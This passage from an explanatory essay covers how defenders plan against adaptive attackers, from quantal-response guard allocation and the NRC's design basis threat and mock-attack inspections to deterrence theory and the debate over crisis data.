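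where n is the number of targets and e is about 2.718. The number λ (lambda) measures how reliably he picks the better target. At λ = 0 he ignores the gains and chooses each target equally often. As λ grows, he becomes almost certain to choose the best one. The formula also means that he makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones.

Suppose the defender in the two-target example always guards A, and λ is 0.25. The attacker gains nothing from striking A and 4 from striking B, so A's weight in the formula is e^0 = 1 and B's is e^(0.25 × 4) = 2.72. He strikes B with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73 percent, and A otherwise. The defender's expected loss is 0.73 × 4, or about 2.9, compared with 4 against an attacker who always chooses the better target.

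She can do better by guarding A about 84 percent of the time. His expected gain is then 10 × 0.16 = 1.6 from striking A and 4 × 0.84 = 3.36 from striking B. The formula gives a 39 percent chance that he strikes A and a 61 percent chance that he strikes B, so her expected loss is 0.39 × 1.6 + 0.61 × 3.36, or about 2.7.

| Attacker | Always guard A | Guard A 84% of the time | Guard A 5/7 of the time |
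|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (chooses at random) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| λ = 0.25 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| λ = 1 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Perfect chooser | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

At λ = 0 the attacker is no different from the hazard, and always guarding A is best. Guarding A only 5/7 of the time limits the loss to 2.9 whatever he does, but it wastes some of the guard's time at B if he often strikes A by mistake. The defender can exploit those mistakes by guarding A 84 percent of the time, which reduces her loss by about 0.2 if λ is 0.25. If she has overestimated them and he chooses perfectly, the change increases her loss by about 0.5.

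A plan for a perfect opponent can also be fragile if the guard does not always turn up. Such a plan makes several targets equally attractive, so a lapse at any one of them gives the opponent a better option. Suppose absences reduce the guard's coverage of each target by 10 percentage points. A perfect opponent could then inflict a loss of 3.9 under the 5/7 plan, by striking A, and 3.8 under the 84 percent plan, by striking B. The difference is small here, but An and colleagues found a larger one in simulations of Boston that allowed for crews being called away from patrols. The quantal response plan did better than the plan for a perfect opponent at every value of λ they tried.

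An and colleagues also tested the idea on people, using seven sets of rewards with 40 players' responses for each. Players chose one of eight targets, knowing the possible rewards and how likely each target was to have a guard, and won or lost ten cents a point. The quantal response strategy did better for the defender on all seven sets than the strategy that assumed a perfect opponent, and the difference was statistically significant on five.

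λ controls how random the attacker's choices are, and it is hard to set for terrorists. The Coast Guard's experts suggested a broad range, and the programmers settled on 0.5 to 4. At 0.5 the attacker chose almost at random among Boston's targets, and at 4 he nearly always chose the same one. The programmers used 1.5 because it gave the best average result across the range. An and Tambe contrast terrorism with poaching, where rangers find evidence of many attacks and can learn from it how poachers choose. Terrorist attacks on ports are too rare to provide that evidence.

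### Inept terrorists

Real terrorists have often performed badly. *Terrorism Since 9/11* (2011), edited by the political scientist John Mueller, collects studies of Islamist plots against the United States, and many of the plotters were incompetent. In December 2001 Richard Reid failed to light the fuse of a bomb in his shoe, and other passengers overpowered him. In December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab set himself on fire with a bomb in his underwear but did not bring down the airliner. In May 2010 Faisal Shahzad left a car bomb in Times Square that smoked but failed to explode. Mueller has long argued that the United States spends far too much on defence against such people.

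Money and scientific training do not guarantee success either. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect with trained scientists among its members, tried to spread botulinum toxin around Tokyo in 1990, apparently without making anyone ill. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in the city, but used a harmless strain of the kind found in animal vaccines. In 1994 it killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto with the nerve gas sarin. In March 1995 its members attacked the Tokyo subway by piercing plastic bags of impure sarin with umbrella tips. They killed more than a dozen people and injured many others, but purer sarin and a better way of spreading it could have killed far more.

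Most of these failures came in carrying out the attack, whereas quantal response describes errors in choosing a target. Reid and Aum Shinrikyo chose targets where many people could have died, then bungled the attacks. Suppose the attacker in the two-target example chooses perfectly, but half his strikes fail wherever he makes them. Every expected loss halves, so 5/7 is still the best probability of guarding A. But the guard now prevents less loss. He cuts the expected loss from 10 to 2.9 against a competent attacker, and from 5 to 1.4 against one who fails half the time. If hiring him costs the equivalent of 5, he is worth hiring only against the competent attacker. A planner who assumes that every attack will work may therefore put her guards in the right places but hire too many.

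One objection is that we mostly hear about the failures, because the police catch careless plotters and competent ones stay hidden. This is a serious problem for cases that ended in arrest before an attack, since many involved an informant or undercover agent, and someone who discusses his plans with a stranger is probably less careful than most. The objection is weaker for Reid, Abdulmutallab and Shahzad, who all reached their targets undetected. If many skilled bombers had done the same, we would have heard about the explosions. The police also didn't stop Aum Shinrikyo's early attempts, which failed anyway and came to light because the sect later succeeded well enough to provoke a full investigation.

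The record therefore suggests that competent mass attacks by such groups are rare. It does not show how many skilled people considered an attack and gave up because of the defences, so it can't by itself justify removing those defences. Inept attackers can also adapt. Iyman Faris, who explored an unpromising scheme to cut the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge, told al-Qaeda that security there was too tight. Abdulmutallab's bomb had little metal for an airport detector to find. After its biological weapons failed, Aum Shinrikyo switched to a weapon that worked. Simple methods also require less skill. Nidal Hasan, another of Mueller's cases, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, in 2009.

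### Sharing a budget with natural disasters

Governments also have to divide money between defending against terrorism and protecting people from floods and storms. Zhuang and Bier (2007) model this choice in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*. The attacker sees how the defender has divided her spending, then decides how much effort to put into each target. In most earlier models, he decides only whether to attack. More effort makes damage more likely but uses more of his resources, and each extra unit of effort or defence achieves less than the one before.

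Zhuang and Bier found that more defence can lead an attacker to try harder, to make up for his reduced chance of success, or to try less, because attacking has become less worthwhile.

A simple formula that fits their assumptions can produce both effects. Suppose the only target is worth 100 to the attacker, and the chance of damage is a/(a + d), where a is his effort and d is defence spending. He chooses a to maximise 100a/(a + d) − a. A little more effort adds as much to the first term as to the second when 100d/(a + d)² = 1, so his best effort is a = 10√d − d, or zero once d reaches 100.

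| Defence spending | Attacker's effort | Chance of damage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

Raising defence from 4 to 25 makes the attacker work harder, so the chance of damage falls only to 50 percent, rather than the 39 percent it would have reached if his effort had stayed at 16. Raising defence from 25 to 64 makes him reduce his effort, so the chance falls to 20 percent. It would have been 28 percent if his effort had not changed.

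A planner who assumes that the attacker's effort is fixed can misjudge how to divide money between terrorism and flood defences. At a terrorism defence level of 4, she would expect one more unit of spending to cut the chance of damage from an attack by 3.8 percentage points, but the real reduction is 2.4. If the same money could cut the chance of equally costly flood damage by 3 points, she would wrongly spend it on terrorism defences. At a level of 64, she would expect another unit to cut the chance of damage from an attack by only 0.25 points, but the real reduction is 0.6, so she might wrongly prefer a flood barrier that achieves 0.4.

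Zhuang and Bier intend their model to provide general insight rather than guide specific decisions. It assumes that each side knows what the other values and how well every defence works, and a real government would struggle to estimate either. Without those estimates, an official cannot tell whether spending more on defence will lead the attacker to put in more effort or less.

Some measures, such as spare capacity in an electricity grid, protect against both terrorism and natural disasters. In *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009) include such protection as a third option, alongside defences against terrorism alone and against natural disasters alone.

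## Planning to a fixed level of attacker at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses different methods to regulate how nuclear plants protect against accidents and attacks. For accidents, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often a reactor's fuel will be seriously damaged. For attacks, the NRC describes an attacker, called the design basis threat (DBT), and requires plants to be able to defeat that attacker, however unlikely such an attack is.

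### From a power cut to a damaged core

A PRA begins with a list of events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or the loss of outside power. Engineers estimate from operating records how often each happens. They then draw an event tree showing which safety systems would have to work afterwards. For each system they draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the system's failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

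Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years on average. Two diesel generators should then start, and each fails to do so once in 50 times. On top of that, a shared cause such as bad fuel disables both once in 1,000 times. If neither starts, operators fail to restore power before the fuel overheats one time in ten. The chance of losing both generators is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.0014, so this path damages the core with a frequency of

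0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 0.000007 per year, or about once in 143,000 years.

Engineers do the same for the other paths and add the results to get the core damage frequency. American regulators have long used one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation as a benchmark. Engineers can also use the calculation to decide where to spend money. In this example the shared cause accounts for about 70 percent of generator failures, so separate fuel supplies would help more than better generators.

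These probabilities don't apply to a saboteur who cuts the power line and blows up both generators, but the fault tree still shows what he would have to destroy. The NRC uses the term "target set" for the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the core, or drain the pool that holds used fuel and expose the fuel. In the example, the target set is the power line, both generators and the operators' means of restoring power, and an attacker must disable all of them to succeed.

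### Describing the attacker

The design basis threat covers the number of attackers, their training, their weapons and their tactics. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a general description and keeps the details secret. Each plant identifies its target sets and writes a plan for detecting the attackers, delaying them and stopping them before they destroy a complete set. The NRC reviews the plan, inspects the plant and stages mock attacks.

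This procedure includes no estimate of how often attackers will come. There have been too few attacks on reactors to calculate a rate, and, as with terrorism in general, a low rate might be due to the defences. Planners using the DBT avoid this problem because they assess only whether the plant's defences would defeat a particular attacker.

The drawback of this approach is that a planner who doesn't know how often attacks will occur can't calculate how much harm another ten guards would prevent, so she can't say whether they are worth their wages. She also still needs a rough idea of which attackers are plausible to justify planning for a small armed team rather than an armoured division.

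### A negotiated level

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its design basis threat (DBT) partly on what it thinks a private company should have to do. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (Holt and Andrews, 2012), a report for Congress, traces this to a 1967 rule that plants need not defend against an "enemy of the United States". Officials had feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. When the NRC strengthened the DBT in April 2003, it said the new version was the largest reasonable threat that a regulated private guard force should be expected to face.

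In March 2006 GAO, Congress's auditors, criticised how the NRC had reached that level. NRC staff had asked the nuclear industry to comment on a draft, and changed some of their proposals after the industry objected to some of the weapons in it. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. GAO answered that the process still made it look as if the industry's view of what was feasible had shaped the threat assessment. It also found that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what a private force could reasonably be expected to defeat.

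GAO did not show that the industry had dictated the result, and any fixed level will exclude some possible attacks. But intelligence analysts should first judge what attackers might bring, and officials should then decide separately how much of that a company must handle and who will handle the rest. If a single process covers both questions, outsiders cannot tell how much of the threat the company is not required to handle.

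A 2007 rule expanded the attack that plants must plan for to include several teams, approaches from several directions and by boat, and a vehicle bomb combined with another assault. The NRC left out attacks by aircraft because it considered defending against them the job of the military and other agencies. In January 2009 its staff proposed adding further capabilities, but the commissioners rejected the proposal in a 2–2 vote, with one seat vacant. According to Holt and Andrews, critics complain that the DBT leaves out weapons that terrorists commonly use, such as rocket-propelled grenades. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also criticised the NRC for not requiring plants to prepare for drones.

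A plant that can defeat the design basis threat (DBT) may lose to a slightly stronger attacker, and planning to the DBT does not measure how quickly the plant's chances of winning fall as attackers get stronger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) addresses part of this problem by requiring plants to limit the damage. All plants must be able to cope with large fires and explosions, and since 2009 new reactor designs must be able to withstand the crash of a large airliner with either the core still cooled or the containment building intact. These measures help whatever caused the fire or explosion, and they do not depend on guessing the size of the attacking force.

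### Staging an attack

The NRC has run mock attacks, called force-on-force inspections, since 1991. Before September 2001 it visited each plant about once every eight years, and plants often recruited the attackers from their own guards, other plants' guards and state police. After redesigning the programme in 2004, the NRC visited every three years and required specially trained attackers. The nuclear industry still manages the attackers, who form two teams. One team belongs to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, and two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, run the other. NRC inspectors and advisers from the US military's Special Operations Command oversee both teams.

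Under the procedure in use through 2025, inspectors spent a week at the plant, studying its defences and trying out attacks on a model of the site, and then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weak points. The mock attackers turned these into detailed plans and rehearsed for two weeks, while the plant prepared the staff who would referee the exercise. During that time, the plant could object to anything it considered unrealistic or beyond the DBT.

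In the final week the attackers tried to reach and "destroy" a target set, using blank ammunition and laser equipment that registers hits. One group of guards fought them while another protected the plant. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 describes the four classes the NRC used to rate the results. In an effective exercise, the guards carried out the approved plan and protected the target set. In a marginal one, they stopped the attackers only after the attackers had "destroyed" part of the set. In an ineffective one, the plan failed and the attackers typically "destroyed" the whole set. The NRC called an exercise indeterminate if something had distorted the result, such as a referee's mistake or guards winning by methods outside the plan.

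### What the results can show

In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a factory that handles highly enriched uranium. The inspections were meant to include 36 exercises, but bad weather prevented two and a government shutdown prevented one. The figures for 2024 come from the previous year's edition of the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*.

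| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 34 | 30 |
| Marginal | 0 | 1 |
| Ineffective | 0 | 2 |
| Indeterminate | 4 | 0 |
| All exercises | 38 | 33 |

From 2018 to 2025 there were eight ineffective exercises, never more than two a year. Holt and Andrews report that in 136 inspections up to 2010, mock attackers destroyed complete target sets ten times. Those inspections typically included three exercises each, so the attackers succeeded in about 2.5 percent of exercises. In 2025 they succeeded in two of 33, or 6 percent, but that does not show that plants have got worse. If the 33 exercises were independent, two failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 20 percent.

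These percentages do not measure the chance that a real attack would succeed. Inspectors aim at weak points, which makes the exercises harder to defend against than an attack by someone who knows less about the plant. But the exercises are also easier in some ways, because plants can object to the attack plan and know the dates in advance, whereas a real attacker would come without warning. The NRC gives them the dates for safety and so that they can schedule two groups of guards. Pauses and simulated explosions can distort the result in either direction.

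The NRC also grades failures leniently. Every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 led to a "green" finding, the lowest of four grades, meaning very low security significance. That grade may be fair if the plant fixed the weakness at once, but it would be an odd description of the weakness itself, which a real attacker could have used to damage the core.

The exercises are most useful for exposing faults that separate tests of the equipment would miss. Suppose an alarm, a steel door and the guards' radios all work perfectly. The door delays attackers for 120 seconds and guards need 90 seconds to reach it, so they arrive with 30 seconds to spare. But if the attackers first set off the alarm at another gate, the guards may run there and need 150 seconds to get back to the door. The defence then fails even though every part of it worked. More tests of the alarm would not reveal this, because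 the failure comes from what the attackers chose to do first.

Mock attacks have exposed problems of this kind. A 2026 NRC background paper for the commissioners says that exercises led inspectors to advise plants on how guards should move and identify targets so that they don't shoot each other. It also says that exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't readily see in the written plans, even after many inspections. Equipment tests remain necessary, because an alarm that fails once in 1,000 uses will almost certainly work during two exercises.

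### Fewer tests, run by the plants

The NRC cut the number of exercises it leads at each inspection from three to two in 2014, and to one in January 2026. If a plant has a weakness that would make it lose one exercise in ten, three exercises would have a 27 percent chance of exposing it, two would have a 19 percent chance and one would have a 10 percent chance. In February 2026 the agency's staff proposed returning to two exercises. They argued in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that a single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the guards and test only one narrow line of attack.

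In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners kept it at one and accepted most of the other proposals. The new inspection procedures took effect on 1 July 2026. Plants may now write the scenarios, but the NRC still chooses the target set, the line of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and must approve the finished scenarios. The NRC is also dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", and a lost exercise will no longer count as a finding in itself. The staff noted that the annual report to Congress would have to change because there would be no formal outcomes to report. Outsiders will then be unable to extend the comparison in the table.

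After 2028 the NRC will stop leading exercises and instead observe one that the plant conducts. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the Bangor Daily News (2026) that this would be a "dog-and-pony show". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said plants know their own buildings best and can make scenarios more realistic. He also said that without labels, both sides will concentrate on learning instead of winning.

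Groom's argument about learning resembles the one for protecting pilots who report mistakes, and it is partly persuasive. A plant that fears a bad grade has a reason to dispute the scenario, as plants have done. But a pilot reports a mistake that has already happened, while a plant that writes its own test can leave out an attack that its guards would fail to stop. Even honest managers may prefer a scenario that their guards have practised. The NRC's background paper lists three protections against such conflicts of interest: independent mock attackers, laser equipment supplied by the NRC and scenarios written by its inspectors. The NRC uses none of them when it observes a plant's own exercise. The commissioners have asked for a transition plan by June 2028, and the value of the later exercises will depend largely on what the plan substitutes for these protections.

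The staff also plan to limit how many of the DBT's capabilities a scenario can include, using a scoring system that the industry is developing. They want to focus on the capabilities that intelligence suggests are most probable and to stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow openings in a security boundary. These changes could make the exercises more realistic, but they bring back the probability estimates that the DBT was supposed to avoid. They would also give attackers a good reason to use the dropped tactics if they learned that guards no longer practise against them.

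### The proposed security rule

In June 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed wider changes. Plants would still have to protect against the DBT, but the NRC would no longer require at least ten armed responders, and with its approval a plant could rely entirely on police or other outside forces. Plants could also adopt the new objective of keeping any release of radiation below a set dose, instead of preventing serious damage to the core.

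The NRC estimates that the proposal, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman objects that the new limit would allow a larger radioactive release than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and that police might arrive late and lack the training to fight terrorists.

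The proposal makes most sense for new reactors that could not release much radiation whatever an attacker did. An owner would have to show that the attackers described in the DBT could not destroy any combination of equipment that would lead to a release above the limit. If the owner could show this without counting on guards, alarms or operators, the plant would be exempt from most of the physical security rules. A reactor that is safe by design also protects against operators' mistakes, and its safety does not depend on staff being alert at night. But the analysis would cover only the combinations of equipment that the analysts had thought of, and only attackers no stronger than those in the DBT.

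## Deterrence and the danger of misreading an opponent

Guards at a nuclear plant can defeat an attack, but they can also discourage one by making it look hopeless. Discouraging an attack, whether with guards or threats, is called deterrence. It works by changing what an actor expects to happen if he attacks, so it works only on someone who chooses to act. A technician who turns the wrong valve by mistake has not weighed the consequences, so no threat would have changed her mind.

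On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner had strayed over Soviet territory, and Soviet commanders took it for an American spy plane. International investigators later concluded that the crew had not noticed that the autopilot was holding the wrong course. The pilots had good reason to fear Soviet air defences, but they did not know they were in Soviet airspace.

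Punishing mistakes can still have some effect, because people choose how carefully to work. A technician who fears dismissal may check the valve twice, but she may also hide her mistake, as American pilots did when the agency that collected reports could also punish them.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability p and pays a penalty if he fails. The defender deters him when

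p × gain − (1 − p) × penalty < value of not attacking.

Each quantity is the attacker's own estimate. A hidden alarm may lead to his arrest, but it cannot deter him if he doesn't know about it.

Suppose an attacker gains 100 if his attack succeeds, loses 50 if it fails, and gets 0 if he doesn't attack. If the attack has a 40 percent chance of success, its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10, so he attacks. The defender can deter him in several ways.

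| Defender's action | Value of attacking | Value of not attacking | Does he attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Cuts his chance of success to 30% | −5 | 0 | No |
| Raises the penalty to 70 | −2 | 0 | No |
| Offers him something worth 15 if he refrains | 10 | 15 | No |

Deterrence by denial lowers an attacker's chance of success, while deterrence by punishment raises the penalty. Denial affects both terms on the left of the condition, because an attacker who is less likely to succeed is also more likely to incur the penalty. Punishment changes only the size of the penalty, which matters little to an attacker who expects to succeed. If the attacker's chance of success were 90 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 900 to deter him.

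Denial also gives some protection when deterrence fails. A steel door delays both an intruder who never thought about the risks and a confused employee, while a threat of prison stops neither. The threat also doesn't deter an attacker who expects to die or is sure that nobody will identify him, and it is unclear what would count as a penalty for an AI system.

The main advantage of punishment is that one threat can cover many targets. A government cannot put a steel door on every building, but it can threaten to imprison anyone who breaks into one. The threat also gives a burglar no reason to move on to the house next door.

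The condition assumes that the attacker is punished only if he fails. This is true of most burglars, but a state that conquers its neighbour may suffer retaliation because it succeeded. If the attacker in the example expects a 50 percent chance that success will bring retaliation and a loss of 60, the value of success to him falls from 100 to 70. The expected value of an attack is then 0.4 × 70 − 0.6 × 50 = −2, so he does not attack.

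A potential attacker also has to guess whether the defender will fight. *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett, 1984) therefore models the attacker as averaging the value of attacking a defender who resists and the value of attacking one who doesn't, weighted by how likely the attacker thinks each response is. A threat that the attacker doesn't expect the defender to carry out has little effect on that average, which is why governments worry so much about whether others believe their threats.

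### When a threat frightens the other side

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two views of what causes wars. In the deterrence model, the opponent wants to expand and looks for weakness. An opponent who wins concessions expects more of them, so the defender should arm and stand firm. People who hold this view often cite Munich in 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. He occupied Prague six months later and invaded Poland six months after that.

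In the spiral model, the opponent mainly wants to be safe. When the defender arms, the opponent fears an attack and arms in return. The defender knows that her weapons are defensive and assumes that he knows it too, so she takes his response as proof of hostility and arms further. Both sides end up less safe, although neither wanted a war. The defender should have reassured the opponent, but under the deterrence model, reassurance would be a mistake.

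The deterrence condition helps explain how a threat can backfire. Suppose the defender raises the penalty to 70 by moving troops to the border, which lowers the value of attacking from 10 to −2. If the opponent thinks the troops are there to invade him, the value of not attacking may fall from 0 to −20. He would then attack, because −2 is better than −20. Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, note that specialists in nuclear strategy have long studied this danger, since one side's preparations to deter an attack can look like preparations to launch one.

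*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) describes how, in July 1914, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his assistant that if Russia mobilised, Germany would have to strike at once to have any chance of winning. A week later he drafted a telegram saying that the military preparations of Germany's neighbours would force it into a quick decision. Russia was mobilising to protect Serbia from Austria, but Bethmann thought this made waiting more dangerous for Germany.

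Germany had motives besides fear, however. Earlier that month, Bethmann had encouraged Austria to attack Serbia, although he thought Russia was about as likely to fight as to back down. A government can take a risk in the hope of gain and then attack out of fear, so a planner may need elements of both models to understand the same crisis.

Frightened and greedy opponents are both strategic adversaries in the sense that they study the defender's moves and adapt to them. They differ only in what they want, which is hard to observe because both arm themselves and say they are acting in self-defense.

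The cost of guessing wrong depends on the policy as well as the opponent. Suppose the defender faces these losses.

| Policy | Loss against an expansionist | Loss against a frightened opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten | 2 | 10 |
| Conciliate | 20 | 1 |
| Build defences that cannot be used to attack | 4 | 4 |

Let q be the probability that the opponent is an expansionist. The defender's expected loss is 10 − 8q if she threatens him and 1 + 19q if she conciliates him. If these were her only choices, she should threaten whenever q is above one-third. At exactly one-third, her expected loss is about 7.3 under either policy. It would be only about 1.3 if she knew which opponent she faced, so she should accept a loss of up to 6 to find out.

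Purely defensive measures lose 4 in either case. They are the best choice if q is between about 16 and 75 percent, which covers most of the range in which she is really unsure. Jervis argued in a later article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), that states can escape much of the spiral when defensive weapons differ from offensive ones. A minefield along a border threatens nobody who stays on his own side. Many weapons serve both purposes, though, and a shield can look threatening if it would let its owner attack without fear of retaliation.

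### Threats that leave something to chance

A defender's threat may be so terrible that nobody believes she would carry it out. For example, if two countries can destroy each other, neither can easily persuade the other that it would deliberately start a nuclear war over a distant city. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed solving this problem with a "threat that leaves something to chance". The defender does something that might lead to war by accident or loss of control, and the risk continues until one side backs down.

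Suppose that a defender would lose 20 units of value if she gave up a disputed territory, and that each side would lose 1,000 in a war. If she threatens to start a war over the territory, the opponent will doubt her, because she would lose 1,000 to avoid losing 20. But she might take a step that carries a 1 percent chance of war, such as sending warships into waters where the two navies could collide. Each side would then lose 10 on average. She would rather accept this than lose the territory, and if the territory is worth only 8 to the opponent, he should back down.

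If the territory is worth 15 to the opponent, neither side wants to give way first. Each may accept another 1 percent risk of war, and then another, because each time it expects to lose less from the added risk than from giving way. After ten such steps, the chance that war has broken out is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 percent.

Schelling's threat relies for leverage on the same errors that other safeguards try to prevent, so it works only if something really could go wrong. A government that puts better locks on its weapons and better checks on its warning systems makes an accidental war less likely, but it also loses some of this leverage.

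The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shows the kind of risk he meant. The United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles. On 27 October Soviet officers on the island shot down an American reconnaissance plane without permission from Moscow, and another American plane strayed over Soviet territory because of a navigation error. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. The fear that events were getting out of control probably influenced both leaders, but one more mistake might have started a war.

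The method also requires the opponent to understand that both sides are in danger and that he can end the danger by backing down. A frightened opponent may mistake an accident for the start of an attack. In a crisis that one side has deliberately made dangerous, officers might be more willing to believe a false warning like those of 1979 and 1980.

### Do threats work in international crises?

Huth and Russett tried to test deterrence statistically. They looked for crises since 1900 in which one state, the challenger, threatened another with force and a third state, the defender, threatened to respond. Researchers call this extended immediate deterrence, "extended" because the defender is protecting another state and "immediate" because the challenger has already made a specific threat. General deterrence stops the challenger from making a threat at all.

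Huth and Russett (1984) studied 54 cases and found that deterrence was more likely to succeed when the defender had close economic and political ties to the threatened state, and when the local military balance favoured the defender. Alliances, nuclear weapons and the defender's firmness in earlier crises were not consistently associated with success. Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, used a revised list of 58 cases and found that deterrence was more likely to succeed when the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory.

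These results suggest that denial matters more than the power to punish, but they are correlations among a small number of very different crises. Huth and Russett report that their statistical models correctly classified 78 percent of the 1984 outcomes and 84 percent of the 1988 outcomes. Guessing "success" every time would have been right in 59 percent of the 1988 cases.

That 59 percent represents 34 successes in 58 crises. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, disputed most of the cases. They researched and coded the crises, asked their students to do the same independently, and met with them to settle differences. According to Fearon, they examined 67 cases from the two lists and accepted only ten as genuine attempts at extended immediate deterrence. At most two of the ten succeeded.

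| | Cases accepted | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Huth and Russett, 1988 list | 58 | 34 (59%) |
| Lebow and Stein, from both lists | 10 | 2 at most (20%) |

The main disagreement was about intentions. Lebow and Stein rejected many cases because they found no good evidence that the challenger had seriously intended to attack or the defender to resist. For example, they thought Germany never seriously considered attacking France over Morocco in 1911, and that there was no evidence the Soviet Union was planning to attack Turkey in 1947. If a state was never going to attack, a threat cannot have stopped it. They also argued that some cases were attempts at compellence, which means making an opponent undo or stop something it is already doing.

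Huth and Russett replied that researchers often lack documents that would reveal a government's intentions, and that any test of intentions needs fixed rules that do not depend on how the crisis ended. They relied on what states said and did, such as moving troops. For another Turkish case, from 1946, they used British intelligence reports of Soviet military movements. They rejected the charge that they had misread the history but accepted a few changes. For example, they dropped the case of Britain's attempt to protect Ethiopia in 1935 because Britain had made only one verbal threat.

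They also objected to the two remaining cases that Lebow and Stein counted as successes. In 1964 the United States threatened to cut off Turkey's economic aid if it invaded Cyprus, not to use military force. In 1967 Egypt's effort to protect Syria from Israel worked for only a week.

A defender in a crisis cannot read the challenger's private papers, so a list of cases limited to proven plans of attack would leave out many situations in which she has to decide. But if the list includes bluffs, the success rate partly measures how often challengers bluff. Neither 59 nor 20 percent is a good estimate of the chance that a threat will stop an opponent who is determined to attack.

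### Why believable threats may fail more often

Fearon argues that the two counts differ largely because challengers choose which crises to start. A state that expects the defender to fight will usually not issue a challenge unless it wants something badly. When it does, the defender's threat to resist is believable, but the challenger has already taken that threat into account.

Suppose two defenders each face 100 states that might challenge them. In each group, 80 are opportunists who will back down if the defender responds with a threat, and 20 are determined enough to attack anyway. The first defender looks ready to fight, while the second does not.

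| | Looks ready to fight | Looks unready |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists who start a crisis | 5 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Determined states that start a crisis | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total crises | 15 | 80 |
| Crises in which her threat works | 5 (33%) | 60 (75%) |
| Attacks | 10 | 20 |

The first defender suffers half as many attacks as the second, because most of her deterrence worked before any crisis began. A researcher who studied only the crises would miss this and conclude that looking ready to fight makes threats less effective. Lebow and Stein kept only cases with convincing threats, so they would have selected crises like those in the first column.

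Fearon illustrates the argument with two German decisions. In 1902 American officials told Germany they would not oppose the use of force to collect debts from Venezuela, as long as Germany took no territory. When the United States later massed warships in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although historians still argue about how serious the American threat was. In 1914 German leaders took Russia's threat to fight much more seriously than they had taken the American one, but they had expected it and went to war.

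The data partly support Fearon's explanation. He found that threats failed more often when the defender was an ally or neighbour of the state it was protecting, both of which made the defender more likely to fight. Trade did not fit this pattern, because it made the defender more likely to fight but threats were also more likely to succeed. His explanation of the gap between the two counts is persuasive, but the evidence that selection causes the gap is weaker.

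Lebow argues elsewhere that deterrence is inherently and seriously flawed, both as a strategy and as a theory. The crisis record does not establish this, because deterrence would have a low success rate in crises if it had already discouraged the opponents who were easiest to deter. *Practicing Coercion* re-analyses both sides' data and concludes that Lebow and Stein's cases support the theory's central claims better than its defenders' cases do. *Conceptual and Selection Bias Issues in Deterrence* uses a new list of crises from 1895 to 1985 and counts compromise as a separate outcome. It finds that alliances are a more reliable guide to states' behaviour than earlier work had suggested.

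Studies of deterrence need to account for compromise because many threats are part of a negotiation. At Munich, Hitler called off an imminent attack partly because Britain and France had hinted that they would fight, and partly because they gave him much of what he wanted. A researcher who has to classify that outcome as a success or a failure will leave out either the effect of the threat or the concessions.

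### Catching criminals and punishing them

Researchers have many more crimes to study than international crises. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on policing and punishment and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost.

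Some of the evidence on certainty comes from sudden changes in policing. In September 1944 German forces occupying Denmark arrested the Danish police. Robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which street patrols do little to prevent, rose much less. After terrorists bombed a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government put police guards outside Jewish and Muslim institutions across the city. The economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2004) that car thefts on the guarded blocks fell by about 75 percent relative to other blocks. This evidence is unusually good because the government chose the blocks to prevent bombings, not in response to car thefts.

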